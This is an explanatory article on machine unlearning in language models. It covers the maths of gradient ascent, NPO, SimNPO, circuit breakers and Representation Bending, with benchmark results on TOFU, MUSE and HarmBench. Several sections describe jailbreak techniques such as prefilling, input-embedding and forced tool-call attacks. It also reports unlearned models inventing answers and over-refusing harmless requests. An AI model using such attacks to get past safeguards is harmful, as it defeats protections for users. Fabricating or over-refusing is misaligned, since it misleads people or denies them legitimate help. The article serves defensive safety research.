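# Unlearning Without a Fixed Target Output in Language Models

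## What unlearning asks of a language model

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing chosen content from a trained model while keeping its other abilities. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to Cao and Yang, who in 2015 imagined systems that could forget particular data, and anything derived from it, on demand. Most early work responded to privacy law, particularly the European Union's "right to be forgotten". With large language models, people also want to remove copyrighted books, false or outdated facts, and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

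Unlike a database, a language model does not store what it has learned in rows, so information cannot be removed from it by deleting a row.

### From text to probabilities

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer first adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector (an operation called attention) and then transforms the result with a small neural network. A layer's output vector for a token is called the token's representation, or hidden state, at that layer. In the text "The capital of France is", the representation of "is" starts as the same vector that "is" gets in any text. A few dozen layers later, it contains enough information about France and capitals for the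 model to favour "Paris" as the next word.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's representation into one score $z_i$ for every entry $i$ in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

To produce a reply, the software picks a next token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, given a question $x$, is therefore a product:

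$$p(y \mid x;\theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\theta)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers in its layers.

Training adjusts the weights to make a given text more probable. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) writes the usual loss as $\ell(y \mid x;\theta) = -\log p(y \mid x;\theta)$. An answer with probability 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. The gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and the training program moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A full training run repeats this step a great many times on text about many subjects, so what the model learns from one document ends up spread over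 weights that also serve other purposes. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) gives this entanglement as a reason why targeted removal tends to damage unrelated abilities.

### The forget loss and the retain loss

Unlearning by further training uses the same machinery with a different loss. It needs two collections of text. The forget set holds the texts or questions whose content the model should lose, and the retain set holds those on which it should behave as before. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the general problem as

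$$\min_\theta \; L_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, L_r(\theta; D_r)$$

where $D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ the retain set, $L_f$ the forget loss and $L_r$ the retain loss. The number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the exchange rate between them. At zero, nothing in the objective protects the model's other abilities. At a very high value, the cheapest solution is to leave the model almost alone. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, allow for a further term that penalises distance from the original weights.

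The retain loss usually takes one of two forms, as Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, explain. One is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. The other is the KL divergence between the new model's next-token probabilities $p$ and the original model's probabilities $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The KL divergence is a sum over the vocabulary, measured in nats, and is zero only when the two distributions give every token the same probability. The training loss trains the model to predict the text in the retain set, whereas the KL form trains it to match the original model's predictions, including its mistakes.

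The retain set is only a sample of what the model should keep. In one common benchmark it consists of questions that closely resemble the forget set, and in Fan and colleagues' experiments it is general text from Wikipedia. The retain set does not directly protect abilities that resemble nothing in it.

The forget set need not come from the model's training data, as *Large Language Model Unlearning (2023)* points out for harmful behaviour. In its experiments, a model trained away from sample harmful answers gave almost no harmful replies, even to harmful prompts outside the forget set. This result is welcome if unlearning means removing a behaviour, though it is strange if unlearning means undoing the effect of particular data.

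### Two aims under one name

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position*, an International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper, that language model researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning". They would reserve it for data removal, where someone specifies an exact subset $F$ of the training data $D$ and the method must produce a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the rest of $D$.

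Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the data, so the definition compares two distributions over models. Write $\Theta'$ for the unlearned model and $\Theta_R$ for the retrained one. A widely used version of the requirement, borrowed from the privacy literature, says that for every set $S$ of possible outcomes

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$$

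and the same with $\Theta'$ and $\Theta_R$ exchanged. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, inspecting the finished model reveals almost nothing about which of the two procedures produced it.

This standard can be stricter than it looks. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and later has to unlearn them. A model that refuses every question from that dataset would pass many current tests. But if the traces improved its mathematics in general, a model retrained without them would lack that improvement, so the unlearned model should lack it too. The standard is milder when the same fact also appears in the permitted data, because the retrained model would still learn it and the unlearned model should therefore keep it.

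Removing a dangerous ability is a different task. Yoon and colleagues point out that "forget how to make bombs" doesn't specify whether the model should lose only the instructions or also much of the related chemistry, and that no dataset determines which, so somebody has to choose a policy. They would call the methods "suppression", "obfuscation", "editing" or "refusal", depending on what each one does. They accept that "unlearning" might remain as an umbrella term with qualifiers such as "data" or "behaviour", provided each qualifier has its own standard of proof.

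Triantafillou and colleagues make a similar distinction but reverse the names. They call data removal "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for cases where the forget set contains examples of something larger. In their example, a dataset of shapes, the forget set contains one star and two circles, while many other circles and few other stars remain. A model retrained without those three items still gets the circles right, because it can learn about circles from the rest, but it fails on the star. Untraining should reproduce exactly that behavior, while unlearning "circles and stars" should make the model fail on all circles and stars.

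They argue that a behaviour has an ideal reference in principle, which is a model retrained without any example of that behaviour. They concede that in practice nobody may be able to list all the examples, and that a general capability arising from many kinds of data may have no natural set of examples. So for a dangerous ability, the reference exists at best in theory, and researchers have no actual model to compare against.

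For data removal, the reference model is well defined, but retraining to produce it is usually infeasible. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) names two obstacles, the scale of the training data and the secrecy of commercial datasets, which outside auditors cannot inspect. Yuan and colleagues add that even a developer with full access would struggle to find every passage related to the content to be removed. Each new request would also require retraining from the start.

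### Three test sets

Most of the evidence on unlearning comes from a few public question sets. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, so that no existing model could know the facts. A model first trains on all 4,000 pairs and must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors while remembering the others.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which measures a model's ability to answer 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that leads to or is closely related to hazardous knowledge, to limit what the test itself reveals. An unlearned model should score close to 25%, the expected score from guessing.

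MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), has 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Researchers compare a model's score before and after unlearning to check whether the method damaged its other abilities. A drop suggests that the method removed more than it should have.

TOFU avoids the retraining problem because the invented facts enter the model in a short, late round of training. Repeating that round without the forgotten authors takes little compute, and the resulting model serves as the reference. Yoon and colleagues therefore count TOFU, when researchers use it with that reference, as a test of machine unlearning in their strict sense, and WMDP as a test of capability suppression. But Fan and colleagues found that the extra round of training on TOFU makes a model substantially worse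 at following instructions before any unlearning begins.

In TOFU, the ideal is a model retrained without the forget set. Yuan and colleagues asked one such model about the parents of an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa. In the dataset her father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed, but the retrained model replied that the father was a renowned makeup artist and the mother a research scientist. GPT-4o, used as a judge, classed 74% of the retrained model's answers on the forget set as hallucinations, meaning plausible inventions. Yuan and colleagues conclude that imitating such a model is a poor goal, since people may believe and repeat what it makes up. Yoon and colleagues reply that data removal was never meant to guarantee truthful answers. Both are right about their own aim, but a designer still has to decide how the model should respond to questions about the removed data.

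### What should replace the answer

The forget loss can take three forms. A target-free objective penalises closeness to the forgotten content without specifying an output or internal state to reach. The simplest example is gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the training loss so that the old answer becomes less probable. An objective with a neutral destination steers the model to a fixed internal vector or output distribution that contains no answer, such as a random vector or equal probability for every token. An objective with a written target trains the model to give some other text. In Yuan and colleagues' version, that text is a random choice from 100 variants of "I don't know".

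Published classifications are similar to this one but not identical. Fan and colleagues sort twelve methods into divergence-driven, representation-misaligning and rejection-based families. The representation-misaligning family includes methods that aim at a random vector, but it also includes representation rerouting, which has no destination because it only penalises similarity to the original representation. Yuan and colleagues call unlearning "targeted" if the designer specifies the model's response and "untargeted" otherwise, so training a model to give every token equal probability counts as untargeted. Qiu and colleagues sort methods by what the loss measures (text, output distribution or internal activations), so they group gradient ascent with refusal training, because both losses are computed on text. Sorting by destination makes it easier to ask how tightly each loss constrains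 the model.

The harmful region is the set of outputs or representations that express the content to be forgotten. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) uses the phrase for part of a model's representation space. It suggests that unlearning aimed at this region can miss jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around safeguards, because they can shift a harmful request towards the representations of ordinary ones. The safe region of an objective is the set of all outputs or representations that the objective accepts for a forget-set input, meaning that the forget loss is low there.

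Suppose a model has learned that the invented novelist Odalys Brennermark was born in Trieste, and the forget set contains the question "Where was Odalys Brennermark born?" with that answer. The table lists five possible replies and shows whether each would fall in the safe region of a simple version of each objective. The neutral destination is equal probability for every token, and the written target is "I don't know."

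| Reply | No target | Neutral destination | Written target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Odalys Brennermark was born in Trieste." | no | no | no |
| "She was born in Lisbon." | yes | no | no |
| "I don't know." | yes | no | yes |
| Tokens picked at random from the vocabulary | yes | yes | no |
| "In the Italian port where James Joyce taught English." | yes | no | no |

The last row shows that an output the loss treats as "safe" can still be harmful. A target-free loss that scores only the recorded sentence does not penalize a paraphrase that reveals the answer, so its safe region overlaps the harmful region. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work that found probability moving from the forgotten sentence to others with the same meaning.

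If the neutral destination is an internal vector, the objective doesn't directly constrain the text. The safe region is then a small neighbourhood in representation space, and the remaining layers determine the reply. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) asked a model unlearned in this way about Vioxx, a painkiller that left the market because of its cardiovascular risks. The model gave a fluent but made-up description.

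In this example, the target-free objective has by far the widest safe region, but experiments would have to show whether a wider region lets the model change less. It is also the only one of the three objectives that would accept the makeup artist and research scientist answers, which are the kind a model gives when it has never seen the data.

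## Pushing forgotten content away without naming a destination

A target-free objective needs only examples of what the model should stop producing. *Large Language Model Unlearning* argues for this approach when a developer has a list of harmful answers and no good replacements. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train a chat model, uses people's judgements of both good and bad answers, and may need many rounds before harmful words become less likely than helpful ones. A developer who only wants to stop the harmful answers can lower their probability directly, because the gradient shows how to move the model away from a bad answer even when there are no examples of a good one. The forget set is usually small, so the training also takes little compute.

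Answers chosen as good examples can also be harmful. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, examined a well-known dataset of paired answers in which people had marked the better answer in each pair. The preferred answers were only slightly less harmful than the rejected ones, and a noticeable share were toxic, so a model that learns to imitate them picks up some of that harmful behavior. In the paper's experiments, training the chat model Alpaca on only the preferred answers from a safety dataset made it less harmful, but its MMLU score fell from 38.6 to 33.2.

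A third argument, which applies to data removal, is that without the retrained model, any target the designer picks is a guess at its output. Ji, Liu and colleagues add in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* that common guesses, such as a uniform distribution, make the model lose grammar along with facts. A target-free objective avoids the guess and allows any other behaviour, in principle the one closest to what the model already does. Ji and colleagues still consider the missing target a defect, because something has to determine the model's final behaviour.

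### Gradient ascent

With the sign of the training loss reversed, gradient ascent minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log p(y \mid x;\theta)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. The intuition is that if the model learned a text by moving its weights one way, moving them the other way should roughly undo the learning.

The trouble is that the logarithm of a probability has no minimum, so training can always lower the loss further, however improbable the answer becomes. The loss is $-13.8$ at a probability of one in a million and $-230$ at $10^{-100}$.

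The gradient makes this worse. For a single token $y$ with score $z_y$, differentiating through the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_j} = \mathbf{1}[j=y] - p_j$$

where $\mathbf{1}[j=y]$ is one for the forgotten token and zero for every other. If the scores could move independently, a step of size $\eta$ would lower the forgotten token's score by $\eta(1-p_y)$ and raise each other score by $\eta p_j$. When the model gives the forgotten token a probability of 0.99, its score falls by only $0.01\eta$. When the probability is already down to 0.01, the score falls by $0.99\eta$, so the push is strongest on tokens that the model has already stopped producing. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, make the same point with a linear classifier. For an example that the classifier has already forgotten, the gradient keeps a roughly constant size,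 so the weights can travel away from their starting point at a steady rate for as long as training runs.

Under the formula, the remaining tokens gain the lost probability in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternatives gain most. Early on, this can be what a designer would choose, since the runner-up to "Trieste" is probably another city. But the updates keep pushing, and they change the same weights the model uses for all other text.

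Ji and colleagues trained a model to forget a document about Isaac Newton, using gradient ascent combined with a KL penalty on retain documents. The retain documents covered Aristotle but not the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. When asked when and where each of the three was born, the model answered as before after one epoch (a pass through the data). After five epochs, it replied that it couldn't know the birth details of historical figures when asked about Newton. It still answered correctly about Aristotle, but no longer did so about Hinton. After ten, it answered the Newton question with "Sorry" followed by "Christmas" over and over, and its other two replies also broke down into "Christmas". Newton was born on Christmas Day, so the collapsed model was repeating a word from the answer it was supposed to forget. Nobody had trained the model to refuse in this experiment, so the refusal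 at epoch five presumably came from its earlier chat training.

Zhang and colleagues call this failure catastrophic collapse and measured it on TOFU with two scores. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained one, using the probabilities each gives to wrong and right answers on the forget set. A value above 0.05 means no significant difference, which they count as meaningful forgetting. Model utility combines nine scores on retained authors, real authors and general facts into a number between 0 and 1. When the task was to forget two authors, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated sharply. With 10 or 20 authors, forget quality never reached 0.05. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when the best step occurs, which makes it hard for a developer to stop training at the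 right time.

Adding a retain loss to gradient ascent reduces the drop in utility but does not prevent it. When Ji and colleagues trained a model to forget 20 authors, utility fell from 0.62 to zero under gradient ascent alone and to 0.17 with a retain loss. Gradient ascent may still be good enough for a developer who only needs to stop harmful answers. *Large Language Model Unlearning* acknowledges that others call the method coarse, but it reports a near-zero rate of harmful replies, which supports using the method for this narrower goal.

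### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in the same paper, keeps the direction of gradient ascent and reduces the push as forgetting proceeds. It starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of answers. For each question $x$ there is a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and the loss is

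$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was under the original model, or the rejected answer becomes less likely.

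A forget set contains only rejected answers, so Zhang and colleagues drop the term with $y_w$. Write $r = p_\theta(y \mid x)/p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the ratio of the answer's new probability to its original one. With a factor of 2 for convenience, the remaining loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(-\beta \log r)\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^\beta\right)\right]$$

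Since $r^\beta$ can't be negative, the loss can't go below zero. To find the gradient, note that the original model is fixed, so $\nabla \log r = \nabla \log p_\theta$ and therefore $\nabla r^\beta = \beta r^\beta\, \nabla \log p_\theta$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is the gradient of gradient ascent, multiplied for each answer by a weight. At the start $r = 1$ and the weight is 1, so the first step is the same as a step of gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, the weight shrinks towards zero. How fast depends on $\beta$:

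| Ratio $r$ | Weight at $\beta = 1$ | Weight at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.67 |
| $10^{-10}$ | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.18 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer must become ten billion times less likely before the weight drops to 0.18. Because $r$ is a ratio for the whole answer, which is a product over its tokens, a 30-token answer reaches this point when the probability of each token falls to a little under half of what it was. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 everywhere and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

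Zhang and colleagues prove how much NPO's weight slows the drift in a simple case, a logistic regression classifier whose forget examples have little in common. Under gradient ascent, the distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps. Under NPO it grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the distance takes roughly the square of the number of steps. Language models are far more complicated, and even in this simple case the drift under NPO never stops completely.

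Duan and colleagues also removed the preferred answers from DPO and arrived at the same loss, apart from a constant factor. They rejected it because they concluded it would lead to "catastrophic unlearning", the problem that Zhang and colleagues say NPO solves. Later measurements partly support both views. NPO holds up much longer than gradient ascent, but it has no term for what should stay the same. In Ji and colleagues' runs with 20 authors, NPO alone left a utility of 0.26, against 0.53 with a retain loss. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, used NPO to remove harmful behaviour from the chat model Mistral 7B. The model's score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades replies out of ten, fell from 7.72 to 4.67 without retain data, but only to 7.31 with it.

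Duan and colleagues' method, distributional dispreference optimisation, uses the model's own answers as good examples. It repeatedly samples answers from the model during training and trains the model to make them more likely relative to the human-labelled bad one. As they claim, the only human labels are negative, but the loss rewards particular texts, so the method is not strictly target-free.

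### What NPO achieved on TOFU

NPO changed what researchers expected from TOFU. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model from 2023. For 10 forgotten authors, only variants of NPO passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality. For 20 authors, only NPO with a retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's utility. After tuning the weight of the retain loss, they could make the model forget 50% and even 90% of the data with forget quality above 0.05 and utility above 0.55, whereas earlier methods had failed at 10%. With NPO and a retain loss, the model's replies to forgotten questions also read better, with fluent sentences in the usual style but the wrong facts, which is close to what a retrained model produces.

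These results somewhat overstate NPO's performance. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues reported each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked, but developers can't find that epoch outside a benchmark because they don't have the retrained model. The same choice also helped the baselines, which would have looked even worse after further training. Ji and colleagues got lower forget quality when they repeated the two-author experiment, with NPO alone scoring 0.66 compared with a nearly perfect score in the original paper. They attributed the difference to random seeds.

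The retain loss protected utility and, up to a point, also improved forgetting. Forget quality rose as Zhang and colleagues increased the loss's weight from 0 to 2, then fell as they increased it to 5. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the specific facts, so the combination resembles the retrained model. If so, the fluent wrong answers come partly from the retain loss. Its examples have the same question-and-answer format as the forget set, so they train the model on the form of an answer without specifying what the answers to forget-set questions should contain.

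### SimNPO

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that NPO is wrong to measure forgetting relative to the original model. Suppose the original model gave one answer a probability of 0.9 and another a probability of 0.001. If training cuts both by a factor of ten, NPO gives them the same weight, although the first still has a probability of 0.09 and the second already posed little risk.

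They call this reference model bias and found signs of it on TOFU with 10 forgotten authors. NPO reached a forget quality of 0.58 on the shorter half of the answers, against 0.81 on the longer half. On answers the original model had strongly memorised, it was close to zero. They also point out that every answer starts with a weight of about 1, however hard it is to forget, so NPO behaves like gradient ascent in the first epoch. In their runs, NPO's utility dropped most relative to their own method during that epoch.

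Simply deleting $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ from the gradient would set the weight to 1 permanently and bring back gradient ascent. Fan and colleagues instead divide the log-probability by the answer's length $|y|$, an idea they took from a variant of DPO. The loss of the resulting method, SimNPO, is

$$L_{\mathrm{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

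They usually set the margin $\gamma$ to zero, because a larger value demands more suppression and can damage utility sooner. If $q = p_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$ is the typical (geometric mean) probability of a token in the answer, the weight on the gradient becomes

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2q^\beta}{1+q^\beta}$$

The second factor depends on how likely the answer is now, regardless of how likely it was at the start. The first factor offsets the effect of length, since the gradient of a longer answer is a sum over more tokens. With $\beta = 1$ and $q = 0.9$, a 10-token answer has a weight of about 0.095 and a 40-token answer about 0.024.

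To check that length was responsible, Fan and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on artificial sequences made from ten symbols, then made it forget two groups of sequences that differed in length. For the same amount of forgetting on the short sequences, NPO damaged performance on the retained sequences more than SimNPO did.

The SimNPO formula has no explicit retain objective, but the method that Fan and colleagues tested adds an ordinary retain loss to it, and their results depend on both. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes SimNPO as working without an explicit retain objective, which is true only of the formula.

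On TOFU with 10 forgotten authors, SimNPO raised forget quality from NPO's 0.79 to 0.99. Utility rose only from 0.57 to 0.58, below the original model's 0.62. Training the model to answer "I don't know" scored about two in a billion on forget quality there. That score is weak evidence about leakage, because forget quality measures resemblance to a retrained model, and a retrained model makes up answers.

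SimNPO's results are weaker on MUSE, a benchmark on removing news articles and books, where it beats NPO but falls well short of retraining. For books, SimNPO scored 48.3 on retained knowledge, about twice NPO's 23.7, but a retrained model scored 74.5. For news, the SimNPO model still scored 44.8 on knowledge it should have lost, compared with 56.9 for NPO and 33.3 for retraining. Some of the gap between SimNPO and NPO on TOFU probably exists because facts learned in one short round of training are easy to remove.

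### Circuit breakers

Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO all change the probability of particular texts, so they may not suppress paraphrases. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, applied the push to the model's internal representations instead. They wanted to stop jailbreaks, which still work on models with refusal training and keep appearing in new forms. Zou and colleagues reasoned that the representations behind a harmful answer should be much the same whichever prompt led to it, so a developer would need examples of harmful outputs but would not have to anticipate every prompt.

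Their main method, representation rerouting, uses a frozen copy of the model and a second copy with small trainable matrices, called LoRA adapters, attached to its layers up to layer 20. The second copy's original weights also stay fixed.

1. The program draws a batch of harmful texts and a batch of retain texts and runs both through both copies.
2. For harmful texts, it compares the two copies' representations at layers 10 and 20. If $h$ is the frozen copy's vector for a token and $h'$ the trained copy's, the forget loss is
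$$L_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}\right)$$
The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
3. For retain texts, the loss is the distance between the two copies' vectors, $L_r = \|h - h'\|$.
4. The program adds the losses with weights that change over the run. At step $t$ of $T$, the forget loss has weight $\alpha(1 - t/2T)$ and the retain loss $\alpha t/2T$. It then updates the adapters.

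For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, $\alpha$ was 10 and $T$ was 150. The forget weight therefore starts close to 10 and ends at 5, while the retain weight rises from near 0 to 5. Most of the pushing happens early, and the retain loss then repairs some of the damage. The run took 20 minutes on one GPU.

At the start, the copies are identical and the cosine is 1. Training turns $h'$ away from $h$ until the two are at right angles, where the cosine, the loss and its gradient are all zero. Any vector at 90 degrees or more from $h$ satisfies the loss, so $h'$ can end up in half of all directions, at any length. Without the ReLU, the loss would keep falling until $h'$ pointed exactly opposite to $h$, which would give training a fixed target direction.

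Half of all directions is also easier to reach than it may seem, because of the number of dimensions. The two language models in the paper have representations of 4,096 numbers. Take a random vector of length one, and choose coordinates so that the first axis lies along $h$. The squares of the vector's 4,096 coordinates add up to one, so by symmetry each averages $1/4096$. The cosine with $h$ is just the first coordinate, and its typical size is therefore

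$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4096}} = \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.016$$

This corresponds to an angle within about one degree of a right angle. A representation unrelated to the original would already be at the edge of the safe region.

However, that calculation counts every possible direction, and a model uses only some of them. If the representations of ordinary texts share a large common component, many harmless ones would have a positive cosine with $h$, and the loss would exclude them. The model's behaviour suggests that the representations do end up somewhere unusual. Zou and colleagues report that the vectors often become much longer, although the loss does not reward length, and that a model under attack may begin a harmful answer and then switch to meaningless text.

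The cosine loss, which has no target representation, has been compared with losses that push harmful representations toward a chosen one. On Llama-3, a loss aimed at a constant random vector, as in the earlier method RMU, failed to converge. Drawing a new random vector with positive entries at each step did converge, but attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time, against 2.5% for the cosine loss, with equal scores on MT-Bench, a test of general ability. On Mistral 7B, the RMU loss allowed fewer successful attacks than the cosine loss (2.8% against 7.0%) but had a lower MT-Bench score (7.1 against 7.5).

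### What circuit breakers cost and prevent

Zou and colleagues tested the models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, both directly and under nine kinds of attack. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. An input embedding attack optimises the vectors that enter the first layer, which requires full access to the model. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded and scores for ability and over-refusal.

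| | Llama-3-8B, original | With circuit breakers | Mistral-7B, original | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeed, average (%) | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |
| Prefilling (%) | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 |
| Input embedding (%) | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 15.7 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
| MMLU (%) | 65.6 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| HellaSwag, everyday reasoning (%) | 78.6 | 76.8 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
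| Refusals of harmless requests (%) | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

Attacks succeeded much less often, including those that weren't in the training data. On a Mistral model with adversarial training, which trains a model to resist one particular attack, attacks still succeeded 31.7% of the time on average. Ability barely changed overall, although HellaSwag scores fell by about two points on both models. Over-refusal on Llama nearly tripled from a low base. Zou and colleagues measured it on 500 harmless requests from real ChatGPT conversations, of which Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time, refused 20.6%.

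The method also worked on models that act through software tools. When an attacker forced Llama-3 to begin its reply with a function call, the model carried out 82% of harmful requests before training and 14% afterwards.

How well this method works depends on which kinds of harm the training examples cover. Zou and colleagues split the harmful texts into six categories and trained a separate Llama-3 model on each. Protection was strong within the trained category and weaker outside it. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, protected against other categories better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. A set of harmful outputs can therefore protect against many different prompts, but it can't be relied on for kinds of harm it leaves out.

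The retain set also complicates the description "target-free". For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues included examples of the model refusing harmful requests, so that training wouldn't damage its existing ability to refuse. They also deleted the user's request from some harmful examples, leaving only the answer, so that the forget loss would act on harmful text instead of on the model's state as it prepares to refuse. The model can then still refuse a direct harmful request in words, and the rerouting takes effect if an attack gets past that refusal.

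When Zou and colleagues removed the refusal examples from Llama-3's retain set, average attack success fell further, from 2.5% to 0.6%, but its MT-Bench score fell too. This suggests that the refusals helped keep the model useful but weren't what stopped the attacks. The small drop in usefulness shown in the table for Llama-3 therefore reflects a loss with no target output combined with examples that have one. Mistral, which had no refusal training to preserve, is a cleaner test of the loss because its retain set had no added refusals. Its results were still strong.

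Yousefpour and colleagues later found much more over-refusal on a harder test, which used harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. The original Llama-3 complied with 92.0% of them, and the published circuit-breaker version with only 52.4%. The published version did as well as the original on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, but XSTest was in its retain set, so that score is weak evidence. When Yousefpour and colleagues trained their own circuit breakers with different data and settings, compliance with the jailbreak-like requests was 89.2%, and average attack success was about the same as for the published version. On Llama-3, the over-refusal therefore seems to come from the training recipe and not from the cosine loss itself. On Mistral, the retrained version complied with 97.6% of the harmless requests, compared with 82.0% for the published version, but attacks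 succeeded 19.2% of the time instead of 11.7%.

### Representation Bending

Representation Bending (RepBend), the method that Yousefpour and colleagues proposed, keeps the push on representations and adds a pull. Let $v_s$ be the change in the model's representations of safe texts since the start of training, and $v_u$ the change for unsafe texts. The loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|v_s\| - \alpha\|v_u\| - \beta\,\overline{\cos}(A_u) + \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

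The first term keeps safe representations where they were, and the last keeps the output probabilities on safe prompts close to the original ones. The second term lowers the loss as unsafe representations move away from their original positions. It applies from layer 20 onward because Yousefpour and colleagues found that bending worked best there. In the third term, $\overline{\cos}(A_u)$ is the average cosine between pairs of representations in $A_u$, a collection drawn from unsafe prompts, so the loss falls as these representations align. The settings were $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.3$.

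The second term has the same weakness as gradient ascent. It is the negative of a distance, so it has no lower limit and keeps falling as a representation moves further away. The circuit-breaker loss stops falling once the new representation is at a right angle to the original, whereas RepBend limits the movement through its other terms and a fixed number of steps, 300 for Mistral and 450 for Llama-3. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sometimes sensitive to the weights of the terms and can produce gibberish.

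The third term partly names a destination. Yousefpour and colleagues say it is meant to steer replies to unsafe requests towards a single "refusal-like" direction. The formula contains no refusal direction, but $A_u$ includes unsafe prompts followed by either harmful answers or refusals. The first term holds the refusals in place, so the easiest way to align all of $A_u$ is to turn the harmful answers towards the refusals. RepBend is best understood as a hybrid that combines a target-free push with a pull towards a written answer that the model already gives.

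They compare the output-level and representation-level methods on Llama-3. The first column gives average attack success on five tests that need no access to the model's internals, and the second gives it on three that do. Ability is the average of eight benchmarks.

| Llama-3-8B | Attacks without access (%) | Attacks with access (%) | Compliance with harmless jailbreak-like requests (%) | Ability |
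|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.1 | 67.2 | 92.0 | 67.1 |
| NPO with retain data | 1.1 | 26.5 | 43.2 | 66.7 |
| Circuit breakers, published | 6.6 | 10.2 | 52.4 | 66.5 |
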